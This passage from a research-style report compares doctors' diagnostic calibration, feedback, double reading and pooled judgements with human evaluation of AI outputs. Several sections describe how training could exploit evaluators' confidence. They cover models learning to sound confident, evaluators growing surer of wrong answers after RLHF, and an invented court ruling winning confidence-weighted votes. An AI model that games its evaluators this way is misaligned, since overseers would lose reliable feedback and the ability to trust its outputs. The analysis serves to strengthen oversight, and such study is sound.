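| Farah, when surer | 99% | 100 | 90% |
| Farah, when less sure | 80% | 100 | 50% |

Dina is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence doesn't help identify which 60 of her verdicts are wrong. Farah is overconfident by almost 20 percentage points on average, yet her confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones exactly as well as Emil's does. A developer who knew Farah's record could read her 99% as 90% and her 80% as 50%, but no such conversion would help find Dina's errors.

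Researchers often measure discrimination with the AUC ("area under the curve"). Here, that is the chance that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Dina's AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing, and Emil's and Farah's are both 0.74.

### Confidence that barely falls

The best-known test of doctors' calibration is an experiment that Meyer and colleagues published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2013. They gave 118 American general internists four written cases, two easier and two harder. The doctors received each case in four stages: the patient's history, the physical examination, general test results and definitive test results. After each stage, they listed up to three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. They diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their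 average confidence was 7.2 for the easier cases and 6.4 for the harder ones.

A rating of 6.4 on such a scale need not mean a 64% chance of being right, so the experiment can't show exactly how overconfident the doctors were. But accuracy fell by nine-tenths on the hard cases, while confidence fell by only a ninth. The experiment's main weakness is that it used only two hard cases, and a case that almost every doctor gets wrong may closely resemble a more familiar disease.

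Some groups do not fit the argument in Berner and Graber (2008), *Overconfidence as a cause of diagnostic error in medicine*, that physicians in general underestimate how likely they are to be wrong. The trainee anaesthetists in *Knowledge, Confidence and Preparedness for Brain Death Determination* answered 80.9% of questions correctly but were confident in only 64.2% of their answers. Their confidence was also a good guide to accuracy, since 90.8% of their confident answers were right, compared with 63.3% of the others. Even so, half of the trainees were confident in at least one wrong answer. The questions mostly tested knowledge of rules and facts, and people may find it easier to tell whether they know a rule than whether they have misread a patient.

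### Experience and asking for help

Experience seems to improve discrimination only up to a point. In *Are Pathologists Self-Aware of Their Diagnostic Accuracy?*, Clayton, Eguchi and colleagues (2023) studied 187 pathologists who diagnosed skin biopsies and 115 who diagnosed breast biopsies. They compared each diagnosis with the consensus of three specialists. The average AUC was 0.64 for skin and 0.66 for breast, which means that pathologists were more confident in a correct diagnosis than in an incorrect one about two times in three. Individual AUCs ranged from 0.37 to 0.87, but each pathologist judged only 48 or 60 cases, so some of that spread is chance. Neither years of experience nor specialist expertise was significantly related to AUC.

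Helm, Baroz and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology*, asked medical students, trainee dermatologists and qualified dermatologists to choose between three diagnoses for each of 50 photographs. The students' confidence exceeded their accuracy by 14.8 percentage points and did not reliably distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. The trainees were overconfident by 5.5 points and the qualified dermatologists by 6.3. Confidence did help distinguish right answers from wrong ones in both of these groups, with no significant difference between them. The groups were small, but the results fit with those of Clayton and colleagues if people learn to recognise their mistakes while they learn the subject and then stop improving.

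Doubt helps only if people act on it. Clayton and colleagues asked the pathologists, for each case, whether they would want a second opinion, although none was available. Among pathologists with an AUC of 0.8, the odds of wanting one were more than four times as high for wrong diagnoses as for right ones. At an AUC of 0.5, the odds were only 1.2 times as high for skin cases and 1.6 times as high for breast cases.

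Other doctors sensed that cases were difficult but did little about it. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, trainee hospital doctors rated the cases they got wrong as more complex and put more effort into them. But they wanted to consult further resources for 68% of their wrong diagnoses and 59% of their right ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors in the experiment by Meyer and colleagues requested more reference materials for the harder cases. They mostly did not seek more tests or consultations, according to *Bold and Wrong*, a report by the malpractice insurer CRICO.

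Practice may help people act on their doubts even after it stops making those doubts more accurate. In the dermatology experiment, the link between low confidence and choosing a step such as a biopsy or consultation was about twice as strong among qualified dermatologists as among trainees. Yet in 12% of the answers on melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, participants chose the wrong diagnosis and recommended doing nothing.

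### Why doctors seldom find out

The usual explanation for overconfidence is that doctors rarely learn how their cases ended. An emergency clinician quoted in *Pneumonia diagnosis performance in the emergency department* said they often hear nothing unless the patient comes back. Clinicians look up the patients they are curious or worried about, which leaves out those they were wrongly sure about.

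Suppose a doctor misdiagnoses 10 of 100 patients. Three return to the same hospital, three go elsewhere and four recover anyway. The doctor hears about three mistakes and may reasonably conclude that 97% of the diagnoses were right. *Autopsy Revelation*, published on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, adds that most patients never have a definitive test. A patient who recovers after a wrong diagnosis therefore looks the same to the doctor as one who recovers after a right one.

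This account is plausible, but the studies of confidence don't prove it. They compare doctors who all work with little feedback, so they can't show how well calibrated the same doctors would be with more. Experiments that provide feedback are a better test.

### How medicine obtains the truth later

The oldest method is the autopsy. A review covered 53 sets of autopsies over four decades and found that, in the median set, 23.5% revealed a missed diagnosis involving the main cause of death. But hospitals do not choose at random which patients to autopsy. The review estimated that a US hospital would find such errors in 24.4% of autopsies if it examined 5% of its deaths, roughly the national average at the time, and in 8.4% if it examined every death.

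Those estimates imply that doctors tend to request autopsies in cases where something was missed. However, AHRQ PSNet cites studies in which clinicians had little or no ability to predict which autopsies would produce a surprise. Part of the gap may come from other differences between hospitals that perform many autopsies and those that perform few. In an older comparison of death certificates with autopsies, about a quarter of the main diagnoses certified as "fairly certain" were wrong, which also suggests that doctors' suspicions are a poor way to choose cases.

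Autopsies have become rare. *Usefulness of Pathological Autopsy for Patients With Malignant Tumors* reports that Japanese doctors performed 40,247 in 1985 and 10,019 in 2019. Better scans have not clearly made them unnecessary. At the hospital studied in *Pulmonary tumor embolism*, 13.2% of autopsies in 1999 and 6.9% in 2019 revealed an error that might have affected treatment or survival, but the numbers were too small to rule out chance as the reason for the drop.

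Breast screening provides late evidence more regularly, because radiologists can go back to the earlier images when a woman develops cancer after a normal result. In *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening*, five radiologists reread 110 such examinations, at first without being told about the later cancers. In 53 of them, none of the five saw anything suspicious. These were not diagnostic errors under Singh and colleagues' definition, because the images offered no opportunity to find the cancer. The radiologists then discussed the other 57 with access to the later images and biopsy results.

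Audits with planted cases show immediately whether a judgment was right, but only for cases that someone has already solved. Follow-up can reveal mistakes that nobody suspected if hospitals track all patients or a random sample, not just the patients clinicians are curious about.

### How hindsight distorts the review

Knowing how a case ended makes its warning signs look clearer than they were. *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* describes a pilot study in which radiologists who knew they were rereading mammograms from women who later developed cancer called some of the images positive more often than radiologists who saw the same images in routine work. *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer* notes that group reviews with all the later images available produce the highest estimates of missed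 cancers. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* included 90 normal mammograms to reduce this bias.

Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome*, measured a related effect on how doctors judge other doctors' work. They sent 191 Dutch doctors descriptions of patients and their care. The doctors read the same description with a good outcome, a bad outcome or no stated outcome.

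| Share who called the care adequate | Good outcome | No outcome given | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | 88% | 84% | 44% |
| Injury | 43% | 31% | 9% |
| Chest pain | 24% | 8% | 5% |

The abdominal pain case described good care, and a bad outcome made doctors judge it much more harshly. The chest pain case described poor care, and the larger distortion came from a good outcome, which made doctors more lenient. In a fourth case, where the care was excellent, the outcome had no effect on doctors' judgments.

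The same bias affects the feedback that trainees receive. Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, asked 62 supervisors to grade a trainee's reasoning in six written cases. In every case the trainee overlooked a second possible diagnosis, for example by treating pneumonia without considering a blood clot in the lungs. The average grade was 6.26 out of 10 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient did not. The pass mark in the Netherlands is 6, so the average grade for the same reasoning was a pass or a fail depending on the patient's outcome. Supervisors who wrote out their comments and then graded again did not change their scores.

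A developer who investigates an incident faces the same problem. If an agent has deleted a customer's files, a reviewer who reads its log will probably find a line that looks, in hindsight, like a warning the evaluator should have noticed. Feedback based on that line could teach evaluators to reject harmless actions. Reviewers could instead read the log mixed in with logs from runs that ended well, without knowing which is which. They should also review some approved outputs that caused no trouble, since some of those will have avoided harm only by luck.

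### Whether feedback helps

In one of the more encouraging trials, Staal, Katarya and colleagues randomly assigned 125 Dutch medical interns to three groups, and 116 finished (*Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, 2023). Everyone diagnosed 20 chest X-rays. One group received no feedback, another learned after each X-ray whether their answer was right, and the third also received the correct diagnosis and an explanation. All then diagnosed ten new X-rays without feedback.

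| | No feedback | Right or wrong | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49% | 65% | 68% |
| Confidence (out of 10) | 5.7 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

If a confidence of 5.7 means 57%, the group without feedback was overconfident by about eight percentage points. The other two groups were not overconfident, mainly because their accuracy had risen to match their confidence. Adding explanations to simple "right" or "wrong" feedback made little difference, and that difference was not significant. Feedback also strengthened the relationship between confidence and accuracy overall, but not on the difficult X-rays. There were only two of those, so the trial provides little evidence about hard cases. The test also followed the training immediately and used the same five possible diagnoses.

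Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues (2021), in *Improving medical residents’ self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, used harder cases. Sixty-nine trainee family doctors diagnosed 12 written cases, and half of them saw the correct diagnosis after each one. Feedback did not improve accuracy (43% with it, 42% without) or calibration. The doctors who received it were less confident than the others when they were right (an average rating of 5.9 out of 9, compared with 6.5) and about as confident when they were wrong. Learning about their mistakes apparently made them more cautious without helping them recognise later ones.

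Kuhn and colleagues set out to extend an earlier experiment, in which the same kind of feedback on easy cases did improve calibration. They suggest that participants in the earlier experiment may simply have noticed that they were usually right and given every later case the same high confidence rating. Those participants would then be like Dina, who is calibrated but can't tell anyone which cases she got wrong.

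The closest test to evaluators' work involved people who label medical images for training AI systems. In *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment*, Schaekermann, Cai and colleagues (2020) recruited ten eye-care professionals to look for four conditions in retinal photographs. Three specialists had disagreed about every image before settling on an answer. After labelling 36 images, half of the labellers saw which of their answers were wrong, and the other half saw this and also read the specialists' discussion of each one. All ten then labelled 36 new images, each matched to an earlier image that the specialists had disagreed about for the same reason.

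Labellers who had read the discussions strongly agreed that they understood the correct answer in 49% of the cases they reviewed, compared with 18% for the others. But their accuracy improved more than the others' on only one of the four conditions, a blocked retinal artery, where it rose from 83% to 93%. With four comparisons, the chance of at least one such result by luck alone is almost one in five. Reading the discussions also lowered the labellers' confidence, which may have been sensible, since they had just learned that specialists found these images difficult too. Everyone received some feedback, so the experiment can't show how much feedback itself helped.

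Feedback can therefore improve accuracy on recognisable, recurring patterns, at least for a short time. There is much weaker evidence that it helps people sense their own errors on hard cases, where developers most need evaluators to express doubt.

### What evaluators know about their own mistakes

Two experiments suggest that evaluators' confidence can mislead. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, freelancers became surer of a model's wrong answers after researching them. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, evaluators were more often certain about wrong answers after the model was trained with RLHF. In both experiments a model had argued for the wrong answer, so the results may not apply when evaluators judge answers presented without an argument. Medical research found that doctors' confidence barely falls as cases get harder, but this is still only a prediction for most evaluation work.

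Evaluators probably have even fewer chances than doctors to learn from their mistakes. A misdiagnosed patient may come back, but an evaluator who approves a faulty program is unlikely to find out that it crashed. The buyer may discard some of an evaluator's ratings, but that doesn't tell the evaluator what was wrong with them. Hidden questions with known answers could provide feedback if companies shared the results, but only on questions that somebody could already answer.

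### Weighting ratings by confidence

Confidence is still tempting to use, because it costs almost nothing to collect. AISI raises two versions of the idea: giving less weight to an evaluator's unsure ratings, or less weight to every rating from a poorly calibrated evaluator. If verdicts are independent and well calibrated, the ideal weight for one given with confidence c is

weight = ln[c / (1 − c)]

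The formula gives no weight to a verdict with 50% confidence, a weight of 0.85 to one with 70% and a weight of 2.20 to one with 90%. Three evaluators like Emil, judging independently and voting, would be right 78% of the time. If the developer counted only their more confident verdicts, and tossed a coin when those were tied or missing, the result would be right 86% of the time. Weighting would not improve the result for three evaluators like Dina. The formula would give Farah's more confident verdicts a weight of 4.60, although her record justifies only 2.20. It would give her other verdicts a weight of 1.39, although they are no better than a coin toss and should get zero.

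The greater danger is an output that makes evaluators confident in a wrong judgment. Suppose 100 evaluators compare two legal memos. The better memo is careful and heavily qualified, and 60 evaluators prefer it with 65% confidence. The other 40 prefer the worse memo with 95% confidence because it cites a decisive court ruling that does not exist.

| Weight of each rating | Total for better memo | Total for worse memo | Lead in the reward model |
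|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 60 | 40 | 0.41 for the better memo |
| Stated confidence | 39 | 38 | 0.03 for the better memo |
| ln[c / (1 − c)] | 37 | 118 | 1.15 for the worse memo |

If the evaluators' votes are weighted equally, the majority outvotes the mistaken minority, and training discourages invented rulings. But if the votes are given the weights that would be ideal for calibrated evaluators, the mistaken minority wins by a wide margin, and training encourages invented rulings.

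Weighting verdicts by evaluators' actual accuracy instead of their stated confidence doesn't necessarily solve this. Suppose that on hidden test questions, verdicts given with 95% confidence are right 70% of the time, and those given with 65% confidence are right 62% of the time. With weights based on these figures, the worse memo still wins by 34 to 29. The weights reflect how often confident evaluators are right about ordinary outputs, not about unusual ones like the memo with the invented ruling. Giving poorly calibrated evaluators less weight may not solve the problem either if well-calibrated ones also believe the ruling is real.

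### When training could exploit confidence

General overconfidence is hard for a model to exploit, because an evaluator who claims to be 95% sure of everything favours neither answer, whatever the model writes. Unwarranted confidence in particular outputs is easier to exploit, because it can depend on how the model writes them. AISI notes that non-experts judge experts' messages partly by their tone, confidence and crispness, all of which a model can learn to imitate.

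Evaluators may also share this error. In *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students*, only 35% of participants correctly diagnosed one of the seven cases, compared with an average of 61% for the other six. Their average confidence was 6.3 out of 10 for that case and 6.7 for the others. Something about the case misled most people without making them feel much less sure. The case had this effect by accident, but training on confidence-weighted ratings would select for outputs that have it.

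If evaluators never learn that they were wrong, the error also meets the remaining condition for exploitability. Even without weighting, a developer who seeks second opinions only on ratings that evaluators were unsure about would leave these outputs unchecked, and a system that uses confidence to divide work between people and models would miss them in the same way.

Developers can find out later whether a judgment was correct more easily than hospitals can. They could choose 500 approved programs at random every month and run far more tests on them than evaluators have time for. If 5% of the programs turned out to be faulty, developers would have 25 mistakes to study. Choosing at random matters because evaluators, like the doctors who could not predict autopsy surprises, may not suspect the programs they wrongly approved. Evaluators could then see the faulty programs again, mixed with sound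 ones, with an explanation of each fault. Including sound programs might help prevent the general loss of confidence that Kuhn and colleagues observed.

The same sample would show whether confidence was worth using. If the developer also tested some of the rejected programs, it could calculate the AUC of evaluators' confidence for each new version of the model. Once the AUC approached 0.5, evaluators would be about as sure of their wrong verdicts as of their right ones, and the developer should go back to equal weights.

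## Second readers and pooled judgements

When evaluators can't tell which of their own ratings are wrong, a developer can ask someone else to judge the same outputs. Many European breast-screening programmes use this approach, called double reading, in which two readers examine every mammogram before anyone decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Records of more than a million of these paired judgements, along with later evidence of who had cancer, show how often two trained people make the same mistake.

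### Ways to combine two opinions

Programmes need a rule for cases where the readers disagree. The simplest is to recall a woman if either reader wants to, and the strictest is to recall her only if both do. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) describe two options in between. The two readers can discuss the case until they agree (consensus), or a third reader can decide (arbitration). A majority vote also settles disagreements, but it needs at least three judgements of every case.

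Suppose each evaluator misses 30% of faulty outputs, and their errors are independent. Two evaluators then both miss a fault 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time.

| Rule | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 30% | 10% |
| Two, either can report a fault | 9% | 19% |
| Two, both must report it | 51% | 1% |
| Two, with a third deciding disagreements | 22% | 3% |

Only the last rule reduces both kinds of error. It gives the same verdicts as a majority vote of three, but the third evaluator checks only the outputs on which the first two disagree, which are 42% of the faulty ones and 18% of the sound ones.

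Real arbitrators are less independent than this. In Scotland they see both earlier opinions, and most English centres in a large trial settled disagreements by group discussion. Arbitration also can't catch a fault that both evaluators miss, because they agree and the output never reaches the arbitrator. The value of a second opinion therefore depends largely on how often two people miss the same fault.

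### When two people miss the same thing

If two judges miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the faults, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ√[m₁(1 − m₁) m₂(1 − m₂)]

If two evaluators each miss 30% of errors, both miss the same error 9% of the time when the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0, 19.5% when it is 0.5 and 30% when it is 1. When ρ is 1, the second evaluator catches nothing that the first missed.

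Two evaluators can make correlated errors even if they never communicate, because some faults are harder to see than others. Suppose half the faults are easy and half are hard, and each evaluator misses 10% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. Each misses 30% overall, but both miss 1% of the easy faults and 25% of the hard ones, or 13% of the total. The effect is stronger if some faults can't be seen at all. In the last column below, a fifth of the faults are invisible to everyone, and each evaluator misses one in eight of the rest.

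| Number of evaluators | Share missed by all, independent errors | Share missed by all, a fifth invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20.2% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 20.0% |

English screening records show that two readers' errors can be strongly correlated. Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, analysed the mammograms of 401,682 women, using only cases in which the second reader did not know the first one's decision. Among women attending for the first time, 1,279 had a cancer diagnosed at that screening, at the next one, or in between. The first reader failed to recall 541 of these women, and the second failed to recall 512. If their errors had been independent, both would have failed to recall about 541 × 512 / 1,279 = 217. Both actually failed to recall 461, which is 85% of the women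 the first reader did not recall. These counts correspond to a correlation of 0.79 between the readers' errors.

Not all of these were mistakes. Doctors found 559 of the cancers only later, including 387 at the next routine screening, which in England is usually three years afterwards. Some of these tumours may have been invisible on the first mammogram, or not yet present. The records don't show how many, but the number affects whether the readers' errors look independent. If 455 were invisible, the readers would have missed 86 and 57 of the remaining 824, with 6 missed by both, which is what independence predicts.

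A more moderate assumption still leaves a substantial correlation. In the study of later-diagnosed cancers described in the previous section, none of five radiologists saw anything suspicious in 53 of 110 earlier examinations. If the same proportion of the 559 English cancers were invisible, both readers missed 192 visible cancers, compared with the 65 expected if their misses were independent. But a cancer that appears only at the next screening is probably less likely to have been visible, so the true excess may be smaller.

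False alarms don't have this problem, because an invisible tumour can't explain why two readers recall the same healthy woman. Among the 85,008 women at first screening who had no cancer diagnosis, the first reader recalled 7,517 and the second 6,878. If their errors had been independent, the two readers would have agreed on recalling about 608 women, but they agreed on 4,492. Something in those healthy breasts evidently looked suspicious to both readers.

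Two evaluators who check the same program should likewise tend to miss the same obscure bug and object to the same odd but harmless line.

### What a second reader adds in practice

Double reading still helps, because the two readers' errors are not perfectly correlated. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) followed the decisions on 805,206 women at 33 English centres. The first reader recalled 4.76% of them. Recalling every woman either reader selected would have raised this to 6.19%, but arbitration reduced it to 4.08%. The second reader alone spotted 627 of the 7,055 cancers found (8.9%). Double reading with arbitration thus recalled fewer women and found more cancers than the first reader alone would have.

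The extra cancers may matter less than the others. They were smaller on average, and more of them were confined to the milk ducts (30.5%, compared with 22.0%). Some cancers of this kind would never have caused symptoms, so finding them can lead to unnecessary treatment.

Without arbitration, a second reader finds more cancers but also raises more false alarms. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, studied 99,013 examinations in the Netherlands, where either reader could recall a woman. The first reader's recalls led to 616 cancers and 2,312 false alarms, or 3.8 false alarms per cancer. The second reader added 82 cancers and 530 false alarms, or 6.5 per cancer. A single reader who lowered the criterion for recall would also have found more cancers and raised more false alarms, and the study can't show which would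 have been better.

The European Commission reviewed older studies, most of them from the film era. In three of these studies, double reading with consensus or arbitration found 83% of cancers and single reading found 75%, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 22% less common with double reading. When the expert panel voted on the size of the benefit, ten members called it small, nine called it moderate and one abstained.

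Such comparisons may overstate the gain. The "single reader" in the English and Dutch data knew that a colleague would also look at every image, and Coolen and colleagues note that readers working alone might have behaved differently. Evaluators who know that four others will rate the same output might also check it less carefully.

The choice of second reader also matters. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) covers 46 studies, with discrepancy rates from 0.4% to 22%. Second readings by a specialist in the relevant part of the body generally led to many changed reports. A changed report isn't always a better one, but this fits the idea that a second opinion helps most when it adds knowledge the first reader lacked.

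### Seeing the first reader's opinion

A second reader who can see the first one's decision may simply follow it. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared blinded and unblinded second readers across 1.1 million English screenings. Among women attending for the first time, second readers agreed with 74.7% of decisions to recall when they could see them and 69.8% when they couldn't. Seeing a decision not to recall had no such influence, and second readers recalled about 2.3% of the women whom the first reader had passed either way. One possible reason is that "no recall" is the usual verdict, so the second reader learns little from it, whereas a recall suggests that there is something to find.

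This influence undermines arbitration, because when the second reader follows the first, there is no disagreement to arbitrate. Recalls were slightly more accurate with blinded reading (22.1% of the women recalled had cancer, compared with 20.6% without blinding), and there was no clear difference in the number of cancers found. But the centres chose whether to blind their readers, and first readers also recalled fewer women at centres that did. First readers had no earlier opinion to influence them, so some of the difference must come from the centres themselves. Six centres that used both methods showed a similar fall in recalls under blinding.

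Cooper and colleagues also cite a Dutch study in which blinded double reading detected 83% of cancers and unblinded reading 76%. The Dutch programme had no arbitration, and blinding led to more biopsies of harmless tissue. Hiding the first opinion therefore seems to produce more independent judgements, but a programme still needs a good way to settle the resulting disagreements.

First readers influence second readers more when the first reader is the senior one. de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, analysed 83,265 examinations by 11 readers in north-east Scotland. The second reader started out blinded to the first reader's opinion but could choose to look at it. The two agreed more often when the more experienced reader went first. Skill alone doesn't explain this, because a senior and a junior reader should then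 have agreed equally often in either order. Four of the ten readers whom the researchers could test had significantly different agreement rates as first and second reader.

Pairs of readers who agreed more often found neither more nor fewer cancers. This is only weak evidence that deference was harmless, because de Vries and colleagues had no data on cancers that appeared between screenings, the ones a deferential second reader would have helped to miss. They also had no record of which second readers had looked at the first opinion, and some pairs had read only a little over 100 cases together.

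A rating company could easily copy the stricter design by hiding earlier ratings, names and ranks until each evaluator has submitted a rating. A reviewer who approves or corrects a colleague's completed rating is an unblinded second reader, so the agreement rate between the two will make them look more independent than they are.

Hiding readers' opinions from each other doesn't remove every influence they share. Readers work through mammograms in batches, so two readers who tire near the end of the same batch might miss the same cancers. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues randomly assigned second readers to examine a batch in either the same order as the first reader or a different one. Changing the order, which didn't affect what the readers knew or looked for, made no significant difference to the number of cancers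 found.

### Pooling larger groups

Researchers have also combined the opinions of doctors who never met. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) used 1,572 cases from a website where doctors and medical students practise diagnosis. Each person submitted a ranked list of possible diagnoses. The researchers gave a first choice one point, a second choice half a point and a third choice a third of a point, then added up each diagnosis's points within a group. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the top three. Individuals were correct 62.5% of the time and groups of nine 85.6%. Even pairs of doctors from outside the relevant specialty were correct more often than individual specialists (77.7% against 66.3%).

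Part of this result could have come from the scoring. Kurvers, Nuzzolese and colleagues (2023), in *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics*, point out that the earlier study combined different names for the correct disease but not different names for the wrong ones. Points for a wrong diagnosis were therefore split among its names, which gave the correct diagnosis an unfair advantage. When Kurvers and colleagues used software to match all the names in 1,333 of the same cases, individuals scored 46% and groups of ten scored 76%. The scores were lower than in the earlier study, partly because the software accepted only exact matches, but pooling still raised them.

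Pooling can also reduce both misses and false alarms. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* (Kurvers, de Zoete and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed the verdicts of 13 chiropractors and radiologists on 300 X-rays of the lower back, 50 of which showed a serious abnormality. Majority votes caught more abnormalities than the average reader and raised fewer false alarms. Going from one reader to three produced most of the improvement.

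But a group doesn't always beat its best member. Kurvers and colleagues scored each reader by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the share of abnormalities caught. In groups of three whose scores differed by less than about 0.17 on average, the vote did better than the best reader. When they differed by more, the best reader did better alone. The arithmetic for independent judges shows why:

| Accuracy of the three judges | Accuracy of the majority |
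|---|---|
| 90%, 85%, 85% | 95% |
| 90%, 60%, 60% | 79% |

In the second group, the two weaker judges can outvote the strong one. A company that knows its evaluators' records could avoid this by grouping people of similar accuracy or by giving the best ones more votes.

Doctors' confidence and seniority are poor guides to whose diagnosis deserves more weight. Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, compared three rules for choosing among the diagnoses of British family doctors. Taking the most common diagnosis worked best. Taking the most confident doctor's diagnosis helped a little with written cases and not at all with actors playing patients. Taking the most experienced doctor's diagnosis generally made the results worse, which is another reason for junior readers not to defer automatically to senior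 ones.

When doctors saw actors playing patients and had no computer support, choosing the most common diagnosis lowered accuracy in 5 of the 12 cases. These tended to be the harder cases, in which many doctors gave the same wrong answer. Systematic error would be expected to produce this pattern, which an average over all cases hides. Pooling ratings of AI outputs may likewise improve accuracy overall while reducing it for the most deceptive outputs.

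### What agreement shows

Companies often use agreement between evaluators as a measure of quality, but even the measurement is tricky when faults are rare. Suppose two evaluators each flag 20 of 1,000 outputs, and 10 of these are the same. They agree on 98% of outputs. But if they had each flagged 20 at random, they would still have agreed on about 96%. Cohen's kappa, the most common correction, is

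κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

which here gives only 0.49. Kappa has its own problem, because it depends on how common the thing being judged is. Quinn and colleagues found that readers at repeat screenings agreed on 90% of women with cancer and 97% of those without it, yet kappa was 0.80 for the first group and 0.51 for the second. They conclude that kappa is unsuitable for screening and for comparisons between groups in which recalls are more or less common. A company that compares kappa for two kinds of fault could therefore mistake a difference in frequency for a difference in the evaluators' reliability.

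Measures of agreement don't show who is right. The English readers agreed on whether to recall 1,148 of the 1,279 women at first screening who had cancer, and in 461 of those cases (40%) they both decided against recall.

Disagreement is often concentrated in borderline cases. In a 2015 *JAMA* study by Elmore and colleagues, 115 American pathologists agreed with an expert panel on 96% of biopsies showing invasive breast cancer but on only 48% of those showing atypia, an abnormality between healthy tissue and cancer. Averaging over both kinds would give a respectable figure but obscure the low agreement on atypia. Evaluators of AI may likewise agree on obviously good and bad answers but be unreliable on close comparisons, which matter most once a model is good.

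### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Experts may also disagree because they want different things. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 replies from four language models to invented users with mental health problems. After spending 90 minutes discussing the rating scales and practising together, the psychiatrists independently scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy and the likelihood of harm.

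The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies rather than from differences between raters or random error. The correlation ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor. Averaging the three ratings raised it to between 0.223 and 0.556. Raters disagreed most about replies on hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, and least about replies on attention disorders.

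Low agreement is not new in psychiatry. Jafari and colleagues cite trials of the profession's diagnostic manual in which kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78, depending on the illness, although the clinicians in those trials were assessing real patients.

There is strong evidence that, on one quality, the psychiatrists consistently disagreed with each other rather than rating inconsistently. That quality was "boundaries", meaning how clearly a reply acknowledged the limits of an AI system, and its ratings were the least reliable. The strictest psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. The most lenient gave 170 replies a 4, and the strictest gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews afterwards, the strictest said that a high score required the reply to state that it came from an AI and not a professional. The most lenient was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be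 therapy. Both standards are defensible, and random error wouldn't produce such a regular gap.

The evidence on the other qualities is less clear. Nobody rated the same reply twice, so the study can't show how often the psychiatrists would have disagreed with themselves. The interviews revealed three coherent outlooks, centred on avoiding harm, encouraging people to seek help and cultural context, but people can give coherent reasons for inconsistent choices. Reliability also looks low when there is little real difference between the things being rated, and the four capable models may often have given similar replies.

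Some of this disagreement would disappear in the comparisons used for RLHF. A psychiatrist who scores every reply two points lower than a colleague does will still prefer the same replies. But disagreement about which features make a reply better would remain.

More psychiatrists would make the average more stable. If one rating has reliability r, the average of k ratings has reliability

kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

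Reaching a reliability of 0.75, which researchers usually call excellent, would take 8 psychiatrists for the most reliably rated quality and 32 for boundaries. The pooled ratings would precisely measure what psychiatrists think on average, but they wouldn't settle whether an AI should remind a suicidal user that it is not a professional.

Raters can agree more closely when the question is narrower. *VERA-MH* (2026), an open-source safety test for chatbots, reports a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 between practising clinicians who had trained with its rubric and rated the same simulated conversations. Its developers had reduced the number of questions and made each answer determine the next question. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different conversations, rubrics and statistics. A strict rubric may also produce agreement by deciding the disputed question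 in advance. If it requires every reply to mention that the user is talking to an AI, the lenient psychiatrist will mark the omission as a failure without having changed their mind.

Repeated judgements by a single judge are even weaker evidence. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) tested the same rubric and found that five runs of one AI judge agreed with each other at 0.92 to 0.98, depending on the model. The judge was consistent, but it could have made the same mistakes in every run.

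### How many opinions a panel is worth

The correlations found in medicine suggest that a panel of evaluators will be worth fewer opinions than it has members. If the errors of n evaluators have an average correlation of ρ, their average rating is as precise as that of

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent evaluators. With a correlation of 0.5, 25 evaluators are worth 1.9 independent ones, and no panel of any size is worth more than two. Three evaluators with a correlation of 0.1 are worth 2.5. A small panel whose members make different mistakes can therefore be better than a large one whose members think alike.

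The experiment by Wen and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the correlation between real evaluators. The students' verdicts correlated at 0.63 with one another and at 0.49 with correctness. After removing the part explained by correctness, the correlation between students is (0.63 − 0.49²) / (1 − 0.49²) = 0.51. A large group of such students would therefore be worth about two independent evaluators. This estimate treats yes-or-no verdicts as continuous measurements and comes from one small group and one task, but it fits the students' shared reliance on a few simple tests.

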